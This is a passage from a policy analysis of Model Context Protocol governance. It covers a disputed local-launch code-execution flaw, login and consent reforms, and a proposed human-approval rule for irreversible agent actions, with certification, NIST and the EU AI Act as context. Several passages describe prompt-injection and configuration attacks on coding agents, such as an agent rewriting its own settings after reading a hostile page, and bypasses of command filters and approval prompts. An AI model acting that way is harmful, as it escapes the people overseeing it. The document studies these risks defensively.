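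VentureBeat sets out the case for refusing to change the design. Stdio is meant to start programs on the machine of whoever configured it, so anyone who can edit the settings already has permission to run programs there. Strictly limiting what stdio may start would break that function. It might also achieve little, because an attacker can put harmful code in the server itself, where a check on the launch command won't find it.

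The strength of this argument depends on who controls the settings. It is a good argument for a developer who deliberately installs a server on a laptop. It is weaker for a web application that accepts settings from strangers, although the application's own developer is best placed to fix that. It is weakest for coding agents. If an agent can edit its own settings after reading a hostile web page, a change to the settings file no longer shows that a person wanted it. This concern is plausible because configuration was the weakest phase for all three harnesses in the *HarnessRisk* tests.

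A confirmation screen helps only if the user understands it. Attacks on Cursor, Claude Code and Google's tool all required some user action to succeed, while attacks on the coding program Windsurf required none. But VentureBeat argues that clicking "approve" isn't informed consent when the screen shows a settings change but not that the change will run a program.

OX's results weaken the case for one of its proposed remedies. Flowise and Upsonic, two tools for building agents, already restricted which commands users could enter, and OX got past both filters. flyingpenguin cites Flowise as proof that developers can't solve the problem by themselves, but a similar filter in the official kits might well have failed in the same way.

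The "dangerous mode" switch is harder to dismiss. It would not have affected most ordinary local servers, and it would have warned web application developers that they were passing strangers' input to a program launcher. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the software company Reputation, told VentureBeat that "guidance is not an architectural control", and that relying on thousands of developers to interpret a trust boundary the same way is a known mistake. He also credited Anthropic with updating its guidance. GitHub's own installation withstood OX's tests, according to SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*, so checks at the point of installation are feasible.

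### Who made the decision?

MCP had belonged to the foundation for four weeks when OX contacted Anthropic. Formally, the Core Maintainers decided on changes to the specification, subject to the Leads' veto, and AAIF's board had no vote. But OX took its proposed fixes to Anthropic, which rejected them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* notes that Anthropic was still responsible for maintaining the official kits even though the Linux Foundation now governed the protocol.

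VentureBeat, SecurityWeek and Tom's Hardware all attribute the refusal to Anthropic, and none mentions a vote by the Core Maintainers or a discussion at AAIF. The maintainers may have discussed it privately. MCP's rules allow this for some matters, and it is normal practice for an unpublished flaw, but there was much less reason for secrecy after 15 April.

Four of the maintainers appeared together at a conference in New York on 2 and 3 April. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), published the day before OX's announcement, covers what they said about security but not this dispute. Nick Cooper of OpenAI called security and authentication one of the most actively changing parts of the specification. Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft said that "no one protocol is going to solve all security challenges".

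A formal vote would probably have gone the same way. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft each employ a Core Maintainer, and both Amazon and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub sided with Anthropic on their own software. Anthropic's continuing influence over MCP may therefore have mattered less to the outcome than the agreement of most large makers of agent software. But a vote would have produced reasons that outsiders could examine and settled who was accountable for the decision.

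### What has changed since

The changelog for the July version of Model Context Protocol (MCP) lists no changes to the way MCP starts local programs. The project instead set out its position in its *Security Policy*, which states that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that the kits do not defend the host application against it. A company that wants to limit local servers' access has to enforce the isolation itself. The full policy also lists intentional behaviours that don't qualify as vulnerabilities, so researchers can know in advance which reports the project will reject.

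The policy also clarifies who handles a report. The maintainers of the affected kit assess it first and check with the maintainers of the other kits. If the fault lies in the specification, they discuss it with the specification's maintainers. A report like OX's should therefore reach the project's maintainers as a group.

MCP also has a forum for such questions. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, dated 13 June 2026, sets up an interest group that anyone can join. The group's scope includes isolating local servers and ways for clients to verify the programs they start. Both facilitators, Den Delimarsky and Paul Carleton, work at Anthropic. The other members listed in June came from GitHub, the retailer Nordstrom, Saxo Bank and the technology company Broadcom.

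The charter put software supply chain integrity on the group's agenda, including whether it belongs in the protocol, the registry or a separate standard. Nobody had volunteered to lead that item. By November, the group was meeting monthly instead of every two weeks, and Model Context Protocol described it as the "first stop" for security topics, which the group checks and passes to the relevant group.

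### The login reform

The other case began with a practical problem for people who run MCP servers. Under OAuth, MCP's login standard, developers traditionally register an application with a login service in advance. This works when a calendar app connects to one calendar company, but the developer of an MCP client and the operator of a server it connects to may never have heard of each other.

Early on, MCP used Dynamic Client Registration, in which an application registers itself the first time it contacts a login service. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) explains that the login service then has to store an unlimited number of registrations, determine when they expire, and accept whatever information each application provides about itself. GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization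 (SEP-991)* describes the same problems from the perspective of a company that runs its own MCP server.

Parecki is also a co-author of the IETF document that the proposal, SEP-991, relies on. Under the proposal, an application's identity is a web address that its developer controls.

1. The developer publishes a small file at that address. The file contains the application's name and the places where the login service may send a user after login.
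2. The application gives the login service the file's address as its identity.
3. The login service fetches the file. It checks that the address inside matches and that the requested return location is on the list.
4. The user sees the application's name and agrees or refuses.
5. If the user agrees, the login service sends a code to the listed location, and the application exchanges the code for an access token.

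A bank could accept any application that follows these steps, or only applications from web domains it trusts, without having dealt with their developers before.

Carleton and Parecki admit that the scheme also has weaknesses. A malicious program on the user's machine can still pose as a well-known application, and they treat a full solution as outside the proposal's scope. The login service has to fetch an address supplied by a stranger, so it needs safeguards against misuse. Adding a third method could make an already confusing part of MCP harder to implement, and they wrote that the project should not adopt their method unless it was clearly better.

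#### From proposal to specification in 141 days

Carleton and Parecki submitted the proposal on 7 July 2025. The specification released on 25 November recommended the new method, according to Model Context Protocol. The wording came from the proposal, which used SHOULD for the new method and MAY for the old one. The new method had a working prototype, and existing products could carry on as before.

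All of this happened while Anthropic owned MCP, so AAIF can't take credit for it. In February 2026, Nalley cited SEP-991 as one of the "proposed solutions" to MCP's authorisation problems, although it had already been in the specification for three months.

MCP also moved faster than the formal standards process. An IETF working group had adopted the underlying document by the autumn of 2025, but the November 2026 edition (Parecki and Smith, 2026) was still a draft. For a year, developers of MCP software have been following a recommendation based on an unfinished internet standard. If the final version differs, they may have to change their products again.

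The July 2026 version went further and deprecated the old method. It remains available for login services that don't support the new one, and under its deprecation policy the project can't remove it before July 2027. The same release prohibits clients from reusing credentials from one login service with another. The Model Context Protocol project gave commercial as well as security reasons for the reforms, because developers had reported spending most of their integration time on authorisation.

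### A third case: consent before installation

Four months before OX began its research, MCP's maintainers had a proposal about a closely related danger. Some host applications let users install a local server with one click, so an attacker could send someone a link that ran harmful commands. In *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, Delimarsky (2025) called for host applications to get the user's explicit consent before running any installation command. The proposal, SEP-1024, dates from 22 July 2025 and has since reached Final status. Delimarsky describes it as establishing a best practice.

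SEP-1024 is the closest of the three to an oversight requirement, because a person must approve a request before it is acted on. It also shows that Anthropic and its colleagues already knew, before OX wrote to them, that starting a local server could run hostile code. They chose to handle that risk through the host application's consent screen and leave the launch code unchanged.

| | Login reform (SEP-991) | Consent before installation (SEP-1024) | Limits on local launching (OX) |
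|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it | An Anthropic engineer and an OAuth specialist | Delimarsky, now a Lead Maintainer | An outside security company |
| How it arrived | Enhancement proposal with a prototype | Enhancement proposal | Vulnerability report to Anthropic |
| Who would do the extra work | Makers of clients and login services | Makers of host applications | Kit maintainers, and developers who rely on unrestricted launching |
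| Who gains most | Server owners, especially companies | People who install local servers | Users of products that accept settings from outside |
| Result | Recommended after 141 days | Accepted | Change to written guidance |

### Do sponsors fix only what blocks sales?

One explanation for these results is that the companies behind MCP fix problems that stop business customers from using it, but resist changes that would make more work for developers.

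The first half fits the login reform well. At the April roundtable, Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services said MCP is valuable to customers as a "control point" where they can apply policy and authentication. David Soria Parra said the foundation's members were giving maintainers more direct input from large companies. When the July version came out, Microsoft vice president Tina Schuchman praised its "enterprise-managed identity," among other things. A bank will probably not open a server if it can't control which applications log in to it, and every sponsor then loses business.

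The second half fits the evidence poorly. Under SEP-991, makers of desktop programs have to publish and maintain a file online to use the recommended method, though they may not have needed web hosting before. Sponsors fully supported the July version, which also broke existing software, because it made MCP easier to run at large scale. SEP-1024 gave makers of host applications a new task, mainly to benefit individual users. MCP's sponsors evidently accept burdens on developers, at least when the burden is small or removes an obstacle to wider use.

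OX's flaw also seems to have affected business customers. Some of the vulnerable products are tools that companies use to build and run agents, and all six live services had paying customers. If harm to businesses were enough to change the protocol, this flaw should have led to a change. Perhaps customers never asked for one, because they could patch or isolate the software and keep using it.

That suggests a less cynical explanation. The login problem needed a common solution because the application and the login service usually belong to different companies, and neither can change the procedure alone. Any host application can restrict what it launches on its own. Maintainers who want a small protocol therefore have good reason to standardise login and leave launch restrictions to each product. But SEP-1024 doesn't fit this principle, since a host application can also ask for consent on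 its own.

How each proposal was presented may matter just as much. Insiders wrote the two successful proposals in the project's own format. OX sent its remedies to one company along with a list of vulnerabilities, and some of the remedies had obvious technical problems. Engineers might react differently to the two approaches even if none of them thought about sales.

These three cases can't separate the explanations, because the successful and unsuccessful proposals differ in author, format, effort required and beneficiary all at once. The sample also includes only proposals that became visible, and one dropped after a discouraging private conversation would leave little trace. The cases do rule out the simpler claims that MCP's sponsors never accept security work that requires effort from developers, and that moving a protocol to a foundation ensures a public decision on a serious security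 complaint.

Largely the same people were in charge of MCP for the login reform, which came before the donation, and the refusal, which came after it, so the dates don't show that the foundation made MCP less responsive. A better test would be to submit OX's "dangerous mode" as an enhancement proposal, with working code and a year for developers to adapt. If the maintainers accepted it, the form of OX's request was probably the main obstacle. If they refused it while approving equally disruptive changes for large customers, the commercial explanation would look much stronger.

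## How to get an oversight requirement into a standard

Suppose a consumer group wants MCP to require host applications to obtain and record a person's approval before any irreversible action. The group employs no MCP maintainers and has no vote at AAIF. It can still propose the rule, because anyone may write a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), but it will need maintainers' support at almost every later step.

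The group would have few precedents to follow. Ou (2026) found no proposal dedicated to human approval in February 2026, and the Model Context Protocol project's index of proposals still listed none in late November. The index leaves out open drafts, so one may be in progress. The closest finished proposals are SEP-1024, which covers consent before installing a local server, and two that cover how servers put questions to users.

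### Four routes

| Route | Who has to agree | Who would have to follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Core specification | MCP's Core Maintainers, with no veto from a Lead | Every product that follows the new version |
| Official extension | The same people | Products whose makers opt in |
| Separate project | AAIF's Technical Committee and board, or another standards body | Whoever adopts it |
| AAIF working group guidance | The working group | Nobody |

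A change to the core specification reaches the most products but is the hardest to get, partly because one of the Model Context Protocol project's design principles is that removing anything from the specification is "nearly impossible". Maintainers who believe that have good reason to refuse a rule they are unsure about. The project tells authors to try an idea as an extension first where possible.

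An extension has its own repository and maintainers, and it can change without waiting for a new version of MCP. It goes through the same vote as a core change, but it is easier to accept because it doesn't make any existing product noncompliant. However, the careless developers the rule is aimed at are the least likely to opt in. Servers could partly make up for this by refusing irreversible calls from host applications that don't support the extension.

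A separate project could serve A2A as well as MCP. *CHEQ* (2025), an IETF draft, is one candidate. It defines a record of a person's decision, signed by the identity service that logged the person in. It also lets a server request confirmation without going through the language model. A small project of this kind might enter AAIF's Sandbox phase, but MCP's maintainers wouldn't have to use it just because both projects were in the same foundation.

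Working group guidance is the easiest route. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF* describes the foundation's working groups as the place "where priorities actually get set". But on 1 November 2026, the foundation's home page listed no oversight standard from any of the seven groups. It did list a shared glossary of agent terms. If the glossary defined "irreversible action", proposals to MCP and A2A could both cite the definition.

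An extension is probably the best start for this requirement. The group could test the idea even earlier, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets developers attach private fields to a tool under a heading called `_meta`. The MCP project recommends such trials to gather evidence before writing a proposal. Ordinary host applications ignore fields they don't recognise, so the group would need a host developer and a server owner, perhaps a bank, who are willing to take part.

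### The SEP procedure

The steps below come mainly from Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*.

1. **Find a working group.** The author takes the idea to the MCP working group that covers the area. These are separate from AAIF's working groups. MCP's interest groups can help to define a problem but can't sponsor a proposal.
2. **Get a sponsor.** The working group agrees to back the proposal, and a maintainer or qualified group lead acts as its sponsor. The Core Maintainers can also sponsor a proposal but generally won't. Until a group agrees, the text is only a public draft outside the formal process. After 180 days without a sponsor, the Core Maintainers mark it dormant and close it, though a new sponsor can revive it.
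3. **Build a prototype.** Reviewers must be able to run it. Pseudocode or a design document isn't enough, but the code doesn't have to be ready for customers.
4. **Enter the review queue.** The sponsor decides when the proposal is ready. Release managers order the queue by fit with the project's roadmap, and then by date.
5. **Win the vote.** All eight Core Maintainers, including the two Leads, can vote over seven days. Acceptance takes five votes in favour, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If neither side gets five votes, the proposal goes back to draft.
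6. **Finish the work.** After acceptance, the author writes the specification text and completes the reference implementation. If the change affects behaviour that a test can observe, somebody must also write a conformance test. The sponsor then marks the proposal Final.

Until late November, when the seven-day vote was introduced, the Core Maintainers decided on proposals at their fortnightly meetings. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's revised rules, they review proposals only during a window that opens six months before each release. They look for a working prototype, benefit to MCP's users and developers, community support, and fit with the roadmap and design principles. Safety is not a separate criterion, so the consumer group would have to present it as a benefit to users and developers.

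A Lead Maintainer can still veto the result. The project's contributor ladder lets a Lead "act alone" where Core Maintainers need several approvals, which suggests that one Lead's veto is enough.

Someone outside the project's GitHub organisation can't open the formal proposal, so a group lead or the sponsor opens it and names the outsider as author. Group leads can close proposals that don't fit the roadmap, but they must give reasons, and the author can appeal to the Core Maintainers.

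#### Which group would sponsor an approval rule?

No existing group clearly fits the rule. The Tool Annotations group comes closest, but it is only an interest group. It could start a working group to sponsor the rule, but a new group needs backing from two Core Maintainers or one Lead.

The Model Context Protocol project's roadmap, published on 16 November, has five priority areas: messaging for long-running work, web transport, agent identity and security, improvements to tools, and developer kits. None of them covers human approval, and proposals outside them face a longer queue and "a higher bar for justification".

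One opening is the identity area, where a working group is forming. Topics under discussion there include "human-presence attestation", which means evidence that a person is present and not only an agent. The consumer group could propose its approval record as a use for that evidence, which would put at least half of the requirement into a priority area.

### How long proposals take

Model Context Protocol's index, *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, gives the date of each proposal. A copy from mid-May 2026 shows which ones had been finished by then.

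| Proposal | Date | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks extension (SEP-2663) | 27 April 2026 | Final by mid-May |
| Deprecating Roots, Sampling and Logging (SEP-2577) | 14 April 2026 | Final by mid-May |
| Questions to the user during a call (SEP-2322) | 3 February 2026 | Accepted by mid-May, released in July |
| Events extension (SEP-3415) | 5 October 2026 | Final by late November |
| Interceptor framework (SEP-1763) | November 2025 | Still a draft in August 2026 |

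The first two took about a month or less, but both dealt with features that MCP already had. Tasks had been an experimental part of the core since November 2025. The index is also overly favorable, because it includes the successes and leaves out stalled drafts.

The interceptor framework is the most relevant to oversight. WorkOS, which sells login software, says it would help determine what an agent may do and what evidence remains afterwards. It has its own working group, and companies are already building on the idea, but it was still a draft nine months after it was filed. Having well-connected authors doesn't guarantee speed. Engineers at GitHub and OpenAI wrote the proposal for labelling sensitive data, and it was also still a draft in the spring.

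SEP-2322, written by Roth and McCaffrey, did better. McCaffrey, a Core Maintainer, also sponsored it. It created the method servers can now use to stop and ask for approval, but they argued for it mainly because it would significantly reduce the cost of running MCP servers at scale. An oversight feature is much easier to get into a standard if it also saves large companies money.

The next version of MCP is due on 30 March 2027, and reviews for it close in mid-January. A group starting in December 2026 should aim for the September 2027 version. Planning for that version begins in late January, and reviews will probably run from about March to July. This leaves enough time to find partners and build a prototype, but little to spare.

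### What a newcomer must invest

The Model Context Protocol project's contributor ladder sets minimum periods for each role.

| Role | Minimum time | Who must agree | What the role adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | none | nobody | Can join discussions and suggest changes |
| Member | 2–3 months of active participation | Two Members or Maintainers from different organisations, or one Core or Lead Maintainer | Can lead a working group |
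| Maintainer | 6 more months | A sponsor and the Core Maintainers | Can merge changes in one area and act as a sponsor |
| Core Maintainer | 6 more months | The Lead Maintainers | Can vote on proposals |

A newcomer therefore needs at least 14 or 15 months to get a vote, and the project warns that it may take longer. The ladder doesn't specify weekly hours, but as a rough guess, attending meetings, reviewing other people's text and maintaining a prototype would take about a day a week, or some 65 working days before the first vote.

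Few organisations should plan on reaching the top of the ladder, because the project deliberately keeps the number of Core Maintainers small and the Leads can turn down any candidate. When Core Maintainers assess candidates, they are supposed to consider whether the group represents MCP's users, including large companies, but the ladder doesn't mention consumers or the public.

Maintainers must also have shown that they can put MCP's interests above their employer's. The rule is meant to stop companies from taking control of the project, but it could count against a campaigner whose employer pays them to promote one requirement. Doing useful work on other parts of MCP could reduce this risk, and it also earns trust.

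Membership is a more realistic goal. After two or three months, a Member can lead a working group if enough senior maintainers agree, and a group lead can help decide which proposals move forward. The consumer group could avoid even that wait by finding a co-author who is already a Member. Engineers at banks would be good to ask because their employers have to explain wrong payments to customers.

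### A draft of the requirement

As an extension, the rule could read as follows.

> An *irreversible action* is a tool call that moves money, permanently deletes data, publishes information, changes access rights, or has another effect the user cannot undo through the same server. A server MUST mark each of its tools as reversible or irreversible, and a host application MUST treat an unmarked tool as irreversible. The user or the user's organisation MAY change a marking, but a language model MUST NOT. Before sending an irreversible call, the host application MUST show a person the server, the tool and the complete inputs, and obtain that person's approval. A language model MUST NOT give the approval. An approval MUST cover only the calls and inputs shown, and MUST expire five minutes after the person gives it. If the person declines or does not answer, the host application MUST NOT send the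 call. The host application MUST record who decided, when, what they saw and what they chose, keep the record for at least one year, and let the user export it. It MUST also attach signed proof of the approval to the call, and the server MUST reject an irreversible call without valid proof.

The rule is meant for agents that make mistakes while using honest servers. It gives no protection against a malicious server that mislabels its tools.

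#### MUST or SHOULD

Clause 3 needs to use MUST, because SHOULD would add little to MCP's current recommendation that a person be able to refuse a tool call. But MUST doesn't guarantee that the clause will be tested. A proposal's conformance test has to map every MUST and SHOULD to a check or a documented exclusion. Clause 3 might be excluded, because a test that reads messages can't tell whether a person looked at a screen.

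Clause 7 can be tested by sending the server an irreversible call without proof and checking that the server rejects it. If the group has to make concessions in negotiation, it should keep clause 7, because it lets the server refuse such calls when the host application fails to supply proof.

#### Who defines "irreversible"

The server's owner knows what a tool does but, like the host application's maker, has an incentive to avoid prompts. The draft therefore gives the user's organisation the final say above a fixed definition, which applies even if the organisation never changes a setting.

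Email shows how hard it is to define which actions need approval. Nobody can reliably unsend a message, so under clause 1 every email needs approval. An agent that answers customers all day would then produce dozens of approval requests. If the definition excluded email, the agent could send a customer's files to a stranger without asking anyone. Under the draft, a person can approve a batch of messages together, or the organisation can mark the email tool as reversible and accept the risk.

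#### What proof to keep

A log entry written by the host application is the weakest proof that a user agreed, because the application could alter it. A signature from the host application shows that nobody changed the entry later, but a dishonest host could still sign a false one. A signature from an identity service, as in *CHEQ*, is better evidence that a particular user was logged in and agreed.

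Caldeira (2026) describes a working demonstration of part of this in *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents*. An agent asks to run a script that deletes part of a production database. The server attaches a signed token to its request for confirmation, and the token comes back with the operator's answer. The server then checks that the token is genuine, recent and meant for the same request, and refuses if any check fails.

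This signature proves only that the server asked the question, not that a person answered it. The token also covers the script's name but not its contents, so somebody could replace the contents in the meantime and get approval for a different deletion. Clause 4 prevents this only if "inputs" includes the script itself, and the final text should make that explicit.

#### When nobody answers

Under clause 5, no response counts as a refusal. If an agent could go ahead after ten minutes without an objection, the approver could still object but would no longer have to approve, and the agent could act without review whenever the approver was asleep.

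In Caldeira's demonstration, the token expires five minutes after the server issues it. That limit suits an operator at a desk, but an overnight agent's request would be refused by morning. The draft therefore starts the five minutes when the person approves. The approval request can wait until morning while the agent continues with reversible work.

### How such proposals fail

**A proposal can stall because it has no sponsor.** In February 2025, before MCP had a formal process, the developer bilby91 (2025), in *[proposal] Add sensitive flag for the Tool* suggested a label for tools that need a person's explicit confirmation. The developer's company, Crunchloop, relied on written instructions to the model, which sometimes failed to produce a confirmation. An earlier discussion of the idea had drawn little interest, and by March the proposal had received one reply, which pointed to two similar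 discussions. Today a draft without a sponsor carries the public GitHub label `wg-support-needed`. A common reason for the problem is that several people propose similar things separately, and they would do better to combine their drafts.

**Weakening to a recommendation.** The same proposal was inconsistent about how binding its label was. In one place the label "mandates explicit confirmation", and in another host applications "may choose" to act on it. A month later, MCP adopted its tool labels as hints that host applications don't have to follow. Outsiders can spot such weakening by comparing successive versions of a proposal and looking for each MUST that has become a SHOULD. They should also check whether the rule still has a test, because the project exempts security recommendations from its conformance requirement if they don't change observable behaviour.

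An extension gets Beta status when one proposal is accepted and Stable status when a second is, but neither status shows that people use it. MCP Apps, which gave the makers of host applications a feature their customers wanted, spread quickly. Tool labels, which mostly make an agent stop and ask, have spread much less evenly. The consumer group should measure adoption by counting the host applications that support its extension by default, and should get commitments from the makers of at least two before the vote.

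People sometimes click through approval prompts or disable them. Ou reports that the coding tool Cline has a "YOLO mode" for skipping approvals, and that some users altered Claude's desktop program to remove its confirmation prompts. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) warns that human approval isn't always advisable when a company runs thousands of agents. These are good reasons to limit the oversight requirement to irreversible actions and to let organisations adjust the list of those actions.

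A company could satisfy every clause of the draft and still have approvers who don't read the requests they approve. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information technology and media, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regular audits of whether the oversight still works. The records under clause 6 would make such audits possible. If a person approves 99% of requests, most of them within two seconds, that person probably isn't reading them. A more direct test is to occasionally insert a harmless request that any attentive person would refuse, such as a payment to an obviously wrong account, and count how many are approved.

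## How a requirement becomes binding

Suppose the consumer group succeeds, and MCP's maintainers accept its approval rule as an official extension with every MUST intact. A company that sells a carelessly built host application can still ignore the rule, because the MCP project has no inspectors and can't fine anyone. The company will add the approval step only if it faces consequences for leaving it out, such as losing a government contract, a large customer, insurance cover or the right to use a name, or being sued.

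### Certified Kubernetes: tests in exchange for a name

By 2017 dozens of companies sold their own editions of Kubernetes, and software written for one edition might not have run on another. The Linux Foundation owned the Kubernetes trademark, and CNCF, which hosts the project, made use of the name conditional on passing tests:

1. A vendor runs the official conformance tests on its own product.
2. It publishes the results and signs an agreement with CNCF.
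3. CNCF checks the results. The vendor may then display the Certified Kubernetes mark and use "Kubernetes" in the product's name.
4. The vendor repeats the tests on a newer version at least once a year.

The scheme opened in November 2017 with 32 certified products and later grew to more than 100. Vendors test their own products, which would normally be a serious weakness, but any customer can run the same tests and compare the results.

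Certified Kubernetes has worked well for compatibility, but it was never meant to cover safety. Its tests check only stable features that every distribution must have, so a vendor can ship a product with insecure access settings and still pass. Tests that follow the same principle would not check an optional approval extension. In November 2025, CNCF added a certificate for running AI workloads, but it also mainly covers compatibility.

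Trademark law also limits the approach, because a company that fails a test can usually still say truthfully that its product "works with MCP". A certificate therefore puts pressure on companies only if customers look for it.

### What the MCP and A2A tests cover

The MCP project publishes conformance tests for clients and servers, and uses the results to rank its software development kits (SDKs). A Tier 1 SDK must pass every test that applies to it, and a Tier 2 SDK must pass 80%. The ranking seems to keep the official SDKs up to date. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) reports that all four Tier 1 SDKs supported the July version of the specification by the end of its first day.

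The tiers rank kits, though, not the products that developers build with them. A developer can use a perfect kit to make a host application with no approval screen.

A2A's Technology Compatibility Kit sends requests to an agent's server and grades the replies. It distinguishes between mandatory behaviour, features declared on the agent's card, and recommended behaviour.

Both sets of tests cover oversight only where it takes the form of a message. MCP's tests cover login and the format of servers' questions to users. A2A's tests cover the request to cancel a task, but an agent that replies with the standard "cannot be cancelled" error has followed the protocol. Neither set is designed to check that a person sees a request before the agent acts, or that the agent stops when a task is cancelled.

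A laboratory could check more by testing the finished product than by testing messages alone. It could connect a host application to a scripted model that always chooses to delete something, leave the approval prompt unanswered for ten minutes, and see whether a call reaches the server. This would show the product's default behavior, and the laboratory wouldn't need to know whether a user reads the screen. The test would cost more, and customers could still switch the prompts off later.

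AAIF's board could require products to pass such a test to earn a certification mark. But the board's Platinum members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, whose own products would be subject to the same requirement.

### NIST's initiative and its seat at AAIF

NIST, the US standards agency, can't order private companies to do anything. Its influence comes from federal agencies and their suppliers, who follow much of its guidance. On 17 February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched a programme for AI agents. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides the work into three parts.

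| Part | What the government does |
|---|---|
| Industry-led standards | NIST holds meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines. It also works to keep US leadership in international standards bodies |
| Community-led protocols | NIST looks for barriers to interoperable protocols. The National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source projects, including agent protocols |
| Research | NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security evaluations that protocol designers and consumers can use |

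The science foundation's funding may be the most practical part for anyone working on oversight, because a grant could pay for work that companies leave undone, such as the supply-chain item in MCP's security group that nobody had volunteered to lead.

So far NIST has produced more questions than rules. It began in January with the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked companies, among other things, what support they were seeing for MCP. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* reports that the project behind that paper is considering MCP as one of several standards to build on. The project leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, the ones a bank or a package repository such as PyPI would most like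 to identify. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promised listening sessions, starting in April, on what keeps particular sectors from adopting AI.

Comments on the February paper led to a series of posts on agents' identity. The first, NIST's *Back to the Future*, appeared in August. It warns against giving agents a person's own password and against credentials that last too long. It also raises concerns about frequent approval requests, which it compares to the repeated login prompts attackers use to wear people down. NIST acknowledges that "standards may not exist to govern this challenge" and mentions one remedy AI companies are trying, which is to have the user approve a "flight plan" for a whole series of actions. The consumer group's rule, which covers only irreversible actions and allows approval in batches, is fairly close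 to this advice.

A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October and covered design principles. NIST has also published a playbook for agents that go wrong, but Parnes (2026) complains in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that it leaves the victims exposed.

Federal agencies must use NIST's main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, for their own systems, so a supplement to it would carry more weight than a blog post. In August 2025, NIST proposed such supplements, called overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed only an annotated outline for predictive AI and no draft for agents. (The name changed that month because an executive order told agencies to write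 "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) The overlays will cover the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so even a finished one might do little about an agent that uses valid credentials to pay the wrong supplier.

In October 2026 NIST also joined the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) as one of 18 new Associates, which pay nothing and have no vote. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reports that two US national laboratories, Sandia and Pacific Northwest, and the government of New South Wales had joined in May.

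Associates can propose working groups, and NIST's engineers can contribute to MCP as individuals, like anyone else. Since NIST has staff who specialise in digital identity, it could probably influence that part of MCP without a vote. But people who see NIST on the membership list may wrongly assume that the government acts as a check on AAIF's standards, when NIST has no power to reject one.

### Should governments leave it to industry?

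Three days after the launch, US officials discussed the initiative with representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI at the India AI Impact Summit. Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records broad agreement. Sihao Huang of the White House compared agent protocols to the open protocols behind the internet, which the US government supported and made freely available. CAISI's acting director said the center would bring companies together to agree on voluntary standards. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic wanted standardised, independently verified measures for AI systems, like crash-test ratings for cars.

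There is a good case for this approach because the engineers who build agents know how agents fail and can change a specification in months. Companies also follow standards they helped write, whereas the US government's purchasing mandate for OSI networking standards failed to displace TCP/IP. An open protocol also works across borders, and separate national rules could split it.

Google DeepMind's representative gave another example, HTTPS, which made people willing to type card numbers into websites. The later history of HTTPS shows how an industry standard can gain force without a law. Many ordinary sites stayed unencrypted for years, until browser makers began to label them "not secure". In 2018 Google's Chrome began labeling every unencrypted page this way. The makers of large host applications could put similar pressure on MCP servers that don't label their tools. Pressure on the host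 applications would have to come from server operators, such as banks that refuse payments without proof of approval.

The brake-light example given by CAISI's director is less convincing, because US federal safety rules have required red brake lights since the late 1960s. The director said brake lights are red everywhere because industry agreed on the colour with NIST's help, not because of a government mandate. The federal rules drew on standards that car engineers had already written, so the history supports a different policy, in which industry writes the standard and government then makes it compulsory. Crash-test ratings also depend on outsiders, since a federal agency and an insurer-funded body carry out the main US tests.

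One argument against relying on industry is that all four companies on the panel sell AI, and nobody represented customers, such as an office manager whose agent pays a fraudster. The initiative's stated aims are that people adopt agents widely and with confidence, that agents work securely and together, and that the US keeps its dominance in the technology. Security helps with all of these, but an approval prompt that slows an agent down may not. Voluntary guidelines will also do least for the customers of companies that don't want to follow them.

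Industry-led standards suit some oversight functions better than others. Every company benefits when servers can recognise agents, so standards for agent identity will probably advance with little pressure from government. Approval and interruption requirements burden the agent's maker and mostly protect other people, which is the usual reason for making a safety rule compulsory.

### How the EU AI Act uses standards

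The EU's AI Act states what a high-risk AI system must achieve and leaves most of the technical detail to standards.

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard.
2. Their joint committee, JTC 21, where industry supplies much of the membership, writes a draft.
3. National standards bodies comment and vote.
4. The Commission checks the text against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
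5. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

Companies may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but few will want to, because they would have to persuade a regulator from scratch. The presumption thus gives a voluntary text much of the force of law.

The Commission requested standards in May 2023, but those for high-risk systems were not expected until the fourth quarter of 2026, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). This delay was a key reason why EU lawmakers postponed the Act's duties for these systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. Anyone who can delay a standard may therefore be able to delay the legal duties that depend on it.

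Most agents may also fall outside these duties. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that screens job applicants would be covered, but a general office agent that pays invoices probably would not.

Even for agents that are covered, Gardhouse and colleagues find the rules a poor fit. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it, and lists what they must be able to do, including:

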